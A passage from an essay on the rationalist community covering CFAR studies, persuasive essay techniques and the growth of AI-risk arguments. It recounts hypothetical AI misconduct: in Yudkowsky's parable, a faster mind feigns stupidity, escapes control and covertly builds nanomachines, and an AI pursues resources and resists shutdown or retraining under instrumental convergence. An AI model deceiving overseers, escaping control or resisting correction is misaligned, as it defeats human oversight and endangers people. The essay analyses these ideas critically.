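| Had high test scores | 260 | 5.14 | 4.99 | 0.15 |

Average overconfidence was small, at 0.39 questions in ten, and people with closer ties to the community were less overconfident. But people with high scores on IQ or college entrance tests did as well as the workshop alumni, so the habits may not be the reason. The correlation between closeness to the community and overconfidence was tiny (−0.085), and the alumni's result could come from one badly chosen question. The survey had no control group of people who had never heard of LessWrong. It suggests that regular readers were reasonably calibrated about trivia, but it doesn't show whether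 they learned this from the community.

Philosophers also disagree about what a poor score means. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* reports a new study in which people were again right less often than they expected on certain questions, and examines whether this shows that they are overconfident. One reason for doubt is that a tester can produce the effect by choosing hard questions. For example, if a coin lands heads 80% of the time, you are right to be 80% confident in heads on every toss. But if the tester asks you only about the tosses that came up tails, you will look wildly overconfident.

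### CFAR's own studies

CFAR tested some of its early workshops in 2012 by choosing at random which applicants to admit, and ended up with 15 participants and 17 controls. A year later, income, happiness and exercise showed no visible upward trend. Participants did report more confidence in their ability to solve problems and more emotional stability, but with so few people and so many questions, a result or two could easily be luck. CFAR's staff had expected the trial to settle little and ran it to learn which questions to study next.

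CFAR's larger *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by research associate Dan Keys, compared participants' survey answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers roughly a year after it. Of the 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second. The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to turn away willing participants for a year to create one. Keys gives the changes in standard deviations, so a rise of 0.3 moves an average participant from the middle of the original group to about the 62nd percentile.

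The biggest gain, 0.45, was on questions about using good methods for projects, such as planning for obstacles. Participants also said their emotions helped them more (0.41) and they were more satisfied with their work (0.36). They reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98. Happiness rose by 0.19. Income and working hours didn't change significantly.

Keys also looked for changes in the biases that the workshops were supposed to reduce and found none, but the test was weak. To avoid practice effects, each participant answered a given question only once, either before or after the workshop, which halved the sample for each comparison. On three of the four biases, he couldn't detect any error in the group even before the workshop. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who isn't married. Participants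 had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but you have to consider both cases to see it. Before the workshop, 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% of the other half did, a difference that could easily be chance.

Keys took the objections to his study seriously. If participants had simply been maturing, those who waited longest between surveys should have gained the most, but they didn't. The average gain also didn't shrink when he pressed more people to reply. He had a weaker answer to the worry that people learn at a workshop which survey answers look good. As he points out, the largest gains were on the questions that the classes would have taught people to answer well. Income is less prone to this bias, but a year is a short time for it to change. I would not say the workshops did nothing, since the happiness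 scale is a standard one and people had no obvious reason to inflate their scores.

A member of the 2012 control group complained under Keys's post that CFAR had never published the full results of the randomised trial, and Keys agreed that this was a mistake. Two years later CFAR surveyed all its alumni and interviewed some whose work it admired, but it still had to guess what they would have done without the workshops. Salamon eventually concluded that CFAR had fallen short. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of her retrospective, she thought it was easier, and more immediately rewarding, to convincingly imitate teaching rationality than to develop and test techniques. She called this "guessing the student's password", after a Sequences essay about pupils who repeat the phrases their teacher wants to hear.

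### After the replication crisis

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences while psychologists were publishing surprising experiments. In one, people walked more slowly if they had just read words that suggest old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida". In another, people lied less on a form if they signed it at the top. Psychologists call it priming when something a person has just seen or read affects what they do next.

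Soon after he finished, other researchers began repeating famous experiments of this kind, and many of the effects did not replicate. A few of the original researchers had made up their data. More often, researchers had searched their data until they found a publishable result, which doesn't require any intent to deceive. A psychologist who tests twenty effects that don't exist can expect about one to pass the usual test of significance by luck. The other nineteen are the kind of unpublished failures that Alexander told his readers to wonder about.

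This damaged some essays more than others. In "Priming and Contamination", Yudkowsky starts from the finding that people recall an idea faster when they have just been thinking about a related one, then says that completely irrelevant observations influence people's estimates and decisions. The failed experiments cast little doubt on the recall effect, but they undermine the idea that a stray word can change how people behave, and so also the hope of becoming much saner by guarding against stray words. Yudkowsky had demanded far stronger statistics than usual before he would pay attention to evidence for psychic powers, but few people on the blogs seem to have held priming research to a similar standard.

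Most of the habits the Sequences taught don't depend on any experiment. It makes sense to ask what a belief predicts, or to drop a word that two people use differently, whether or not reading words like "Florida" makes people walk more slowly. It is also still a mistake to think a man is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz at all.

Ozy Brennan, a blogger who has read Yudkowsky since the Overcoming Bias days and helped to analyse the 2014 survey, reached a similar view. Brennan writes that the Sequences failed to make anyone "a rational superbeing, or even noticeably more successful", and that by 2014 people who had attended CFAR workshops often said the main benefit was the company of other alumni. Brennan still recommends many of the essays, including the ones on words, and thinks people can improve their thinking by watching for a few ordinary faults. Brennan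 suggests asking whether someone behaved badly because of the situation, whether an idea seems wrong only because it is weird, and whether one is going easy on one's friends. People can also list the evidence for and against a thought, as patients do in cognitive behavioural therapy, or leave their phone at home if they always check it at dinner. Brennan admits that philosophers and moralists gave some of this advice thousands of years ago.

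Brennan's best example of a lasting result is the way many rationalist and effective altruist organisations hire. Applicants spend about three hours on a task similar to the job's work, and someone marks it without knowing whose it is. The marker may be as biased as anyone else, but can't favour a friend whose work they can't identify.

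## How does a long rationalist essay persuade its reader?

Far more people read the essays than ever went to a workshop. Some of the essays were very long, but readers finished them, and many formed new opinions. Yudkowsky and Alexander used much the same devices to hold their readers' attention and persuade them, and rationalists discussed these devices openly.

### The usual parts

A long essay often opens with a story or puzzle some way from its subject, then states the general principle in plain words once the reader has agreed with a case of it. Alexander once wanted to criticise studies that blame people's attitudes for an outcome without checking whether the attitudes are simply accurate. Because that point is hard to follow in the abstract, he asked readers to imagine researchers who survey people about which of their friends smoke, find that the answers predict who gets lung cancer,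 and conclude that being thought a smoker causes cancer. Most people can see what is wrong with that. In Slate Star Codex's *Nonfiction Writing Advice* (2016), he recommends starting with a concrete example, or with many if the point is very complicated.

The argument then moves in small steps. Alexander advises writers to cut everything into short pieces, because people get a little burst of accomplishment from finishing a paragraph and are happier with a long text if they can be "tricked into thinking it's a series of small things". Each step is easy to accept, so a reader can reach a strange conclusion even though no single step seemed strange. But small doubts add up over a long argument, and few readers keep track of them.

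A long rationalist essay often has an imagined objector speak up at about the point where a reader would start to object. In *Rhetoric for the Good* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who soon afterwards ran Yudkowsky's institute, advised LessWrong's writers to shape readers' expectations so well that they would know the next question and could answer it. He also advised them to keep track of how much disbelief they were creating, and to build up a lot of credibility before saying anything that would provoke serious scepticism. The imagined objector helps readers who had the same objection, but the argument moves on without answering readers who had a different one.

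The author usually gives the idea a name, such as "taboo your words" or "paying rent". People can then use the name in conversation without going through the argument again, and can stop checking whether the argument holds. Later essays that rely on the idea link to the original, so a reader who wants to dispute it has to read another essay, with links of its own.

Muehlhauser thought that rationality and the effort to prevent human extinction needed their own Voltaire, and that "Rhetoric moves minds". He told writers to plan the emotional arc of a post. For example, he advised against opening an article about effective charity with an example from Africa, because the words "Africa" and "charity" together make people feel guilty and hopeless. A commenter added that popular writers must sound as though they are sharing their unfiltered thoughts without actually doing so. The commenter considered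 Yudkowsky a master of this, since his essays are full of "y'know" and "pretty much" but far too tightly written to be first drafts, and admitted to replacing "to some degree" with "sorta" throughout whole paragraphs.

Most of these techniques are ordinary good writing, but they can persuade a reader of a false conclusion just as well as a true one.

### Inferential distance

In October 2007, Yudkowsky gave a reason for the length in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. He wrote that our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people with no writing, where everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why drinking water is a good idea. He thought people still expect to be about one inferential step away from whoever they are talking to.

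Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion. In modern subjects there may be a dozen of these steps. A biologist can justify evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists have learned to value simplicity. To someone who hasn't, that sounds like a weak reason to believe anything. The LessWrong summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Expecting Short Inferential Distances* describes the mistake as explaining only the last step of an argument and leaving out the steps that lead to it from the listener's premises. Yudkowsky's remedy was to start from what the listener accepts and go through every step, so his essays are long and he wanted people to read them in order.

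The part about hunter-gatherers is a plausible story, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it, since anyone who has taught mathematics will have met the problem. One reader, commenting under *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, said they used the insight in every conversation and that it gave a clear form to something they had only vaguely noticed. But the idea also makes it easy for an author to explain disagreement by assuming that the other person missed a step. That is sometimes true, but the other person may have followed every step and think one of them is false. It is also reasonable for a listener to withhold agreement until they can follow the reasoning.

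### Yudkowsky's parable

Yudkowsky posted *That Alien Message* in May 2008, in the middle of a series on quantum physics. He had already told his readers that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, and now he wanted to persuade them that even Einstein was hopelessly inefficient.

In the story, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to change in brightness, roughly one per second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as the ones and zeros of a message, which ends after a month and a half and 4,194,304 changes. The message turns out to be a grid, and after ten years of study the world's scientists are left with two theories. The grid may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops by simple rules.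 Then a second grid arrives, and it fits only the first theory. More grids come, one every ten years, and physicists gradually work out much of the physics of the universe the grids come from.

Yudkowsky then breaks off to give his moral. He compares the grids to the frames of a film and argues that nobody, including Einstein, has come close to learning as much from what they see as a mind could in principle. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not prefer it to Newton's.

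Yudkowsky then answers an objection he says he occasionally hears, that there is a theoretical limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees that there is. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so twenty bits can at best pick out one possibility from a million equally likely ones. But his imaginary scientists are nowhere near that limit. He adds that the power of a supernova is also limited, and that he wouldn't advise trying to shield yourself from one with a flame-retardant jumpsuit.

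When the story resumes, the alien senders are trying to teach humanity to say "rock". They are dim, and so slow that three of their days take half a billion of our years, which makes us about 60 billion times faster. We pretend to be stupid. We persuade them to give us access to their internet, solve their version of the protein folding problem, and get an unwitting stranger to mix the contents of vials sent by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. The aliens never suspect anything. Yudkowsky adds that their own rationalists used to say there was a limit to how much information you can extract from data.

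By now most readers will have recognised the story as one about an AI escaping human control, with humanity in the role of the AI. The role reversal is very persuasive because people find it hard to picture being outwitted by a much smarter mind but can easily picture outwitting a slower one. Readers have also been on the scientists' side since the stars began to flicker, and the person who raised the sensible objection is now on the losing side. Yudkowsky leaves readers to infer what happens to the aliens.

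Some of the argument holds outside the story. The limit on how much you can learn from one bit is a mathematical result. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them, so people do invent theories long before they have the data to test them. Yudkowsky invented the rest. He made the aliens stupid and their network easy to crack, and he gave humanity ten years to think about every frame. These choices are consistent with one another, but they are not evidence of how far ahead of us a real AI would be.

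The falling apple has bothered LessWrong readers, one of whom posted an investigation of it in 2023. Rough arithmetic shows why. The first and third frames of an ordinary video are a fifteenth of a second apart, and an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres in that time. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over two centimetres, that difference is smaller than an atom, and no webcam could show it. Yudkowsky can reply that he only said the superintelligence would be considering Einstein's theory. This makes his claim much easier to defend but also much less alarming, since a theory you can't tell from its rivals isn't much use. The claim is more modest in the summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, where the scientists deduce laws like Galileo's from a frame or two.

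Yudkowsky is also more cautious in the story than in the moral he draws from it. After ten years with the first grid, a planet full of Einsteins can't decide between two theories, one of which is wrong. The third grid forces physicists to make a major change to the theory that won. When people get online, they read the aliens' physics papers, so they rely on experiments that somebody else did.

Readers of the original post on Overcoming Bias raised other doubts. One thought that the clues available to a superintelligence would still fit a wide range of alien psychologies, leaving it unsure how to manipulate anybody. The same reader accepted that an AI able to contact the humans of 2008 could doom them, but saw no reason why the world of 2050 couldn't protect and monitor its communications. Yudkowsky linked back to the parable from two posts in two days during his debate with Hanson in December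 2008, when readers who had followed him in order had already imagined being the faster mind.

### Alexander's demon

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) begins with the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which calls modern civilisation Moloch, after an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice children. Moloch is usually read as American capitalism, a total system that includes the cities, the courts, the banks and the war machine, as in Historical Materialism's *Allen Ginsberg*. Alexander thinks capitalism is a big part of it but doesn't quite fit. He reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them.

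In "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates this, but none can safely stop.

He gives fourteen more examples before he states a principle. In one, rats on an island stop making art because the rats that only look for food have more surviving young. In another, countries spend heavily on armies that mostly sit idle, because any country that stopped might be invaded. In a third, scientists keep using weak statistics because a scientist who was alone in switching to better ones would publish fewer exciting results. He later explained that he had hoped readers would work out the point from what the examples had in common.

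Alexander then states the general pattern. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance do well, and the others must copy them or drop out. In the end nobody has an advantage, and everyone has lost what they sacrificed. The technical name is a multipolar trap, but most readers remember "Moloch". Alexander says that nobody thinks a demon is responsible, and that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to see that no person is running it. One reader wrote that having a single name for the problems that are nobody's fault had fundamentally changed how they saw the world.

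The tone changes constantly. In the middle of the game theory, Alexander describes something like a vision he had on top of a tall building, which he introduces with "Like all good mystical experiences, it happened in Vegas". He recommends such shifts on Slate Star Codex, along with what he calls microhumour, jokes too small to laugh at. His reasons are that readers need regular rewards and that it is hard to hate somebody who is making you laugh.

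In the second half of "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander asks why competition hasn't already reduced everyone to bare survival. He names four things that hold it back: spare resources, physical limits, cooperation, and the need for businesses and politicians to give people some of what they want. He argues that technology will weaken all four. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough that they turn up, but only until a robot can pick the coffee. He takes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same month, the idea that machines smarter than us will design still smarter ones, so quickly that a single machine may be able to suppress all competition permanently. If that machine shares human values, it can protect them, and Alexander calls it a Gardener. He ends with a rival god, Elua, the god of flowers and free love, who has somehow survived.

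| Step in the argument | Main support Alexander gives |
|---|---|
| Competition can leave everyone worse off | An invented country and fourteen examples, some real and some hypothetical |
| Four things hold it back | Historical cases, such as ancient slave-owners who found it profitable to pay wages |
| Technology will weaken all four | Imagined inventions, such as the coffee-picking robot |
| One superintelligence may take control | Bostrom's book |
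| A Gardener could save human values | None beyond the definition |

The support gets thinner towards the bottom of the table, while the writing gets grander. The examples show that such traps exist, but not how often people fall into them, because Alexander picked cases in which cooperation had failed. He himself advises writers who want a sound principle to also present and explain the examples that don't fit it. The list of four restraints partly follows this advice, but scientists later cooperated to raise the statistical standards he had described them as stuck with.

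Other readers quickly found weak points. The blogger behind Nintil thought the pessimism came from an apparent assumption that people are 100% selfish, and that lowering the figure to 95% would go most of the way to letting niceness win. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards asked whether Alexander had ignored researchers such as Joe Henrich and Robert Frank, who study why people cooperate, and why he had to "go transhumanist at the end". Alexander had also described a monarch as standing outside every competition because he has won them all. A reader answered that monarchs must constantly compete to keep the support of the generals and officials they depend on.

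None of these objections addresses the step about superintelligence, which most needs an argument. A reader who has agreed with fourteen examples is inclined to agree with the next claim too, but examples about arms races and hungry rats aren't evidence about how fast machines can improve themselves.

### A post by Hanson

Hanson seldom wrote like this. His post "Fund UberTool?" of 12 November 2008 opens the book of his debate with Yudkowsky (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He begins by observing that some companies make tools and use tools themselves. He says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, the tools may improve together very quickly, but such bursts usually end soon.

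He opens without examples, evidence or an imagined objector, and the invented company in the title, which wants investors to back its plan to improve its own tools, only appears later. He asserts that the bursts run out. But anyone can see that this is an assertion, and an economic historian could start looking for exceptions after reading one paragraph. A reader of "That Alien Message" has to finish it and then work out which parts were argument.

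Hanson loses readers by writing this plainly, because hardly anyone would read about circles of tools for pleasure. Alexander would say Hanson had wasted his "runway", the term Astral Codex Ten's *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice* (2026) uses for the few sentences a writer gets before readers drift off. The post also recommends a conflict or a mystery to keep them reading, and both essays have plenty of each.

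### The critics

In *Rat Traps* (2024), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Sheon Han writes as a former fan who started reading the rationalist blogs in 2015 but never joined the community. He thinks Yudkowsky's habit of reasoning aloud is deeply satisfying at its best, with ideas falling one after another like dominoes. He also found some of the community's book reviews more substantial than those in mainstream publications.

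Han grew bored as imitators turned the style into clichés. Words such as "updating" and "inferential distance", once useful, became signs of membership. He also thinks Yudkowsky never outgrew his own tricks. In a 2024 post on universal basic income, Yudkowsky's friends ask him a question that suits him perfectly, in an unbroken paragraph of 181 words. Yudkowsky answers by describing an imaginary country called Anoxistan and barely touches the research on the policy. After reading another post of about 7,700 words, Han found that the top comment quoted a single paragraph that summed up most of it. The commenter doubted that the rest justified the length.

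Han's most serious complaint is about sources. He says rationalist bloggers draw on the same few books, such as James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, and otherwise mostly cite each other. Alexander largely agrees. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that he heard of Scott's book the way everyone else did, because bloggers kept mentioning it, and that by then reviewing it was the least useful thing he could do. But he did read the book, he points out, while other people now form opinions from tweets about reviews of books. He thinks those opinions mostly reflect the prejudices of the people passing them on. The problem with sources matters more than the clichés because the essays get their premises through links. A reader who finds twenty posts linking to one another may think there are twenty reasons for a claim when all the posts rely on the same argument.

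The critic Elizabeth Sandifer is much harsher in her essay on Alexander, "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing". A blog page headed *Apple Vision Pro, eye tracking, and the cursors of the future* (2024) reproduces its thesis. She thinks he makes readers feel intelligent, as though they were considering serious matters at length, while telling them very little. In her view, he strings together small, shoddy arguments that add up to something banal at best and destructive at worst. She believes he deliberately does this at such length that "smoking guns are hard to find".

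Yudkowsky would say that the length is there to fill in missing steps in the argument, while Sandifer thinks it hides bad ones. A long essay can do both. The length of *Meditations on Moloch* didn't protect its weak points for long, since the critics could state them in a sentence or two. Alexander also advises writers to use words such as "but", "likewise" and "nevertheless" so that readers know what each paragraph is for before they reach its facts. This makes an argument easier to attack, so he doesn't seem to be trying to hide his.

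Sandifer's criticism is stronger if it is about winning trust. Alexander recommends what he calls tribal signals. When he wanted conservatives to accept trigger warnings, which alert readers to upsetting material, he began by saying how much he complains about the social justice movement. This keeps people reading who would otherwise stop, but it has no bearing on whether trigger warnings are a good idea. He also warns against small dishonesties. A writer who can answer 99 out of 100 arguments may be tempted to blur the last one in with the rest, and Alexander is confident that the prose will turn awkward and readers will notice. I am less sure, because a good enough writer can probably do this without any awkwardness.

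The rationalist essay still has advantages over most opinion writing. It has room to show how the writer got from one claim to the next, which a newspaper column rarely does, so readers can often find the exact step they reject. Alexander headed many posts with an "epistemic status", a line saying how sure he was of what followed. Han says the technique was novel until Alexander's fans took it over. In the parable, Yudkowsky similarly says he would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no mind will ever use its data with anything near full efficiency. Alexander advises writers who aren't sure how to answer an objection to make that uncertainty their thesis. He reports that when he has admitted a mistake or a doubt, his readers have praised him and nothing bad has happened.

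The comments also help persuade readers, because someone who has just finished an essay can scroll down and find people arguing with it. One reader of *Meditations on Moloch* had trouble remembering the point by the end, so they condensed the essay into notes and shared them on LessWrong, summarizing the introduction as "no real content".

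## How did the argument for AI doom take shape on these blogs?

In several of his best-known posts about AI, Yudkowsky argues against his own earlier views. He wrote the posts for Overcoming Bias in September 2008, two months before the debate with Hanson, to explain how he had once tried to bring about superintelligence as fast as he could. He refers to his past selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001", and attributes a different mistake to each.

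### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

When Yudkowsky questioned his parents' Judaism as a boy, they told him he would understand when he had more experience. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that he decided anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines clever enough to design better machines soon surpass people, and he knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. When someone asked how he could be sure that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought it was obvious, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics and a chimpanzee can't understand a moral puzzle.

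By 1997 Yudkowsky had what he considered a formal argument for building a superintelligence, which he sets out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, nothing is better than anything else, so someone deciding what to do can ignore that possibility. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it for them. Critics who say that it might wipe out humanity must believe either that this would be right or that nothing is right, and neither is a reason not to build it. The flaw is that Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that whatever convinced a superintelligence would also be what people mean by "right".

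So from 1996 to 2000 he wanted any superintelligence as soon as possible. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he hoped people would try every method that might work, preferably all at once in something like the Manhattan Project. He was in a hurry partly because he feared weapons made with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would come first.

Yudkowsky's doubts started small in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to regret helping. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky describes how he tried to add a fallback morality to the plan, which made him think for the first time about how to write a morality into a machine. He believes this practice mattered more than his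 reasons for starting.

Yudkowsky then wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, a treatise of nearly 300 pages. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But Yudkowsky still thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan and meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. He now thinks he changed his mind too gradually, since each small doubt gave him a chance to repair his arguments and keep the plan.

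He gave it up after trying to write a science fiction story in which a physical effect makes a chosen outcome happen by arranging whatever has to happen first, with no mind involved. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and he saw that this effect resembled both. All three, he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He then asked himself what future his 1997 design would have produced. As far as he could tell, the AI would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose equipment, such as computers with no programs to run.

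*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this realisation to late 2002, while *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a LessWrong page that Yudkowsky helped to edit, says 2003. He wrote the posts from memory about six years later, and he admits that he can't stand reading his old work and that people who were there have corrected him once. His account may be tidier than what happened, but the institute's change of direction shows that he did change his mind.

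Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether superintelligence would be good, but not about how powerful it would be. In 2008 he still described intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, offers evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at every stage of his career. It also credits him with many of the original arguments about AI risk.

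### Why teach rationality first?

Yudkowsky wanted supporters as well as researchers. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he writes that some causes take a little more rationality than usual to appreciate, and that his institute was an extreme case. After years without progress, he turned to "creating rationalists". Someone who feels no more for a billion strangers than for a hundred will give to whichever charity has the most touching story. He wanted to explain why that is a mistake before asking anyone to worry about human extinction. In 2011 he said that the institute had been growing faster since he began explaining the basics.

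He didn't expect all his readers to care about AI. He thought atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana could use the same lessons, and that people who taught rationality should be able to stop talking about their own cause, even if it was the best one.

The lessons did make this cause easier to accept, though. They taught readers not to dismiss an idea just because it sounds absurd, and absurdity is the most common reason for dismissing a story about machines that kill everyone. Readers who set that reason aside were left to judge the argument itself, which Yudkowsky spread over dozens of posts. It has seven main steps.

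### 1. Intelligence is the power to steer outcomes

Yudkowsky makes this point in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, using the device from his unfinished story. AI researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to solve problems or achieve goals. He thought the word "goal" makes people imagine someone who wants something and might reconsider, which nobody imagines a physical effect doing.

"Measuring Optimization Power", a post from October 2008, suggested a way to measure how strongly a process steers outcomes. The method ranks all the possible outcomes by how strongly the process favours them, then finds the share that rank at least as high as the one that happened. If the share is one in 1,024, the process has exerted ten bits of optimization power, because halving the full set of outcomes ten times leaves one in 1,024.

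People often told Yudkowsky that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replied that guns don't grow on trees. That is true, but it took many people several centuries to get from gunpowder to a reliable rifle, so guns are better evidence for the power of civilisations than for the power of one clever mind. Alexander later gave the rationalists' answer that an AI wouldn't start from scratch, because it could use everything civilisation has already built.

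### 2. Possible minds vary enormously

"The Design Space of Minds-in-General" (June 2008) relies on a diagram in which Yudkowsky drew the whole human race as one small dot in a large space of possible minds. He complained that people ask what AIs will do as though AIs were a foreign tribe, when two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

But nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. Engineers choose designs they can understand, and humans are the only example they have of a general intelligence. Yudkowsky had once made much the same objection. In 2002 Emil Gilliam, who had read a draft of his, asked whether he was sticking too closely to the human mind. Yudkowsky answered that people probably couldn't build a completely alien mind because they wouldn't understand it. He later compared this to believing that a flying machine needs feathers because you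 can't imagine flight without a bird.

The comparison shows that people could build alien minds, but not that they will. He also replied that safe minds are a very small target. When he explained this to people who wanted to build AI, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't "win the lottery". He thought they were using their own ignorance as an argument. He was right that ignorance isn't an argument, but the lottery comparison also assumes that the builders have no idea how to aim. Whether they know how to aim is an engineering question that the size of the space of possible minds can't settle.

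### 3. High intelligence does not bring human values

Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky admits that he once defended the opposite view with great ingenuity, so readers who have made the same mistake can give it up without feeling stupid.

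The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Many people object that a superintelligence would notice that paperclips aren't worth making and would rewrite its own goal. Yudkowsky takes up this objection in *Value is Fragile* (2009). A paperclip maximiser would judge a new goal by how many paperclips it led to, and the change would lead to far fewer.

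Some philosophers believe that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully understands one is moved to act on it. If they are right, a clever enough machine might become good by itself, as Yudkowsky hoped in 1997. His later reply doesn't refute this view, but it makes relying on it look unwise, since a chess program's goal is still checkmate however strong the program gets.

### 4. Human values are complex, and losing a part may lose nearly everything

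*Complexity of value*, a page on the Alignment Forum, argues that what people care about can't be compressed into a few simple rules, and that leaving out even a small part of it could lead to results most of us would find unacceptable. The page compares this to dialing a friend's phone number with one of the ten digits wrong, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend.

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines removing one human value at a time. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued our feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had made great discoveries and helped its friends, without doing either. If a mind did not value conscious experience, there might be real discoveries and nobody to enjoy them. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness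 at the top of a list of qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's value.

He had shown the practical problem in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007). In it, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a machine that makes whatever you specify come true. You ask it to move her far away from the building, and it does so by exploding the gas main, which throws her body into the air.

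An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would know what you wanted. The rationalists answered that it could know this without caring about it, so its programmers would have to make it care before it was smart enough to tell them what they should have written.

Another objection is that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. Yudkowsky replied that a mind only needs to explore for a while. Someone with a row of slot machines and unlimited time should try them all until she is fairly sure which pays best, then play that one for ever, since she would gain nothing by getting bored with it.

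Readers raised a harder problem in the comments. If leaving out one value can ruin the future, then a future built on one person's values might be ruined by another person's standards, since people's values differ too. The bleak endings also depend on a single mind getting its way everywhere. Several readers expected competing minds to produce a more varied future, and Yudkowsky could rule that out only by arguing that one AI would get far ahead of the rest.

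He admitted that the claim relied on about 75% of his posts and that summarising them would take more than a day. He wrote that for now he would assume readers knew the arguments and "just deliver the conclusion". This was a reasonable way to save time for regular readers, but anyone else got only the thought experiments and had to take the rest on trust.

### 5. Most goals make resources and survival useful

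This step comes mainly from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same things. Whatever you are trying to do, it helps to have energy and materials, and you can't do it if someone switches you off. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky illustrated it in his blog post *My Naturalistic Awakening* with a universe full of equipment that nobody will ever use. His old AI design would have used people up while stockpiling tools, even though killing them was not one of its goals.

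An AI would also protect its goals. Yudkowsky's example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Likewise, a paperclip maximiser would resist programmers who tried to give it better values. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't prove this formally, because existing mathematics of decision-making broke down when he applied it to a machine that rewrites itself.

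Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best objection of the period on LessWrong in 2012. He pointed out that Google Maps shows you the best route but doesn't try to make you drive it, and argued that people could build powerful AI as a similar tool that gives advice and leaves the decisions to them. Yudkowsky replied that a machine much cleverer than its users could recommend plans whose consequences they couldn't check, so it would still have to know what they cared about. His reply is good when the advice is a plan to redesign the economy, but poor for the many kinds of advice that people can check.

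### 6. Self-improvement may be fast

An AI that is good at designing AI could improve itself, then use its greater ability to improve itself again. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this in 1965. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky compared the process to the first nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9994 more, one improvement sets off a chain of about 1,700 in all, and then the chain dies out. At 1.0006, the chain can keep growing until something else stops it. The two numbers are nearly the same, so the last small step before an explosion might look like all the ones before it.

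Hanson objected that improvements would come from many firms trading with each other, not from one machine. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later made a related point. Longterm Wiki quotes him as expecting self-improving AI to look like AI systems doing research and development "in the same way that humans do". In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding questions whether machines that design machines would be a radical change.

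Yudkowsky argued mostly about how much a self-improving AI might do, and he compared its arrival to the evolution of brains. He could point to past leaps like that one, but his analogy with a nuclear reactor only describes what happens if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other. He later treated the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk, recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, someone wondered whether it might start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists knew enough about nuclei to calculate that it wouldn't. Nobody can do the same calculation for the risk from AI, so great confidence is hard to justify on either side.

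### 7. The first serious failure may be final

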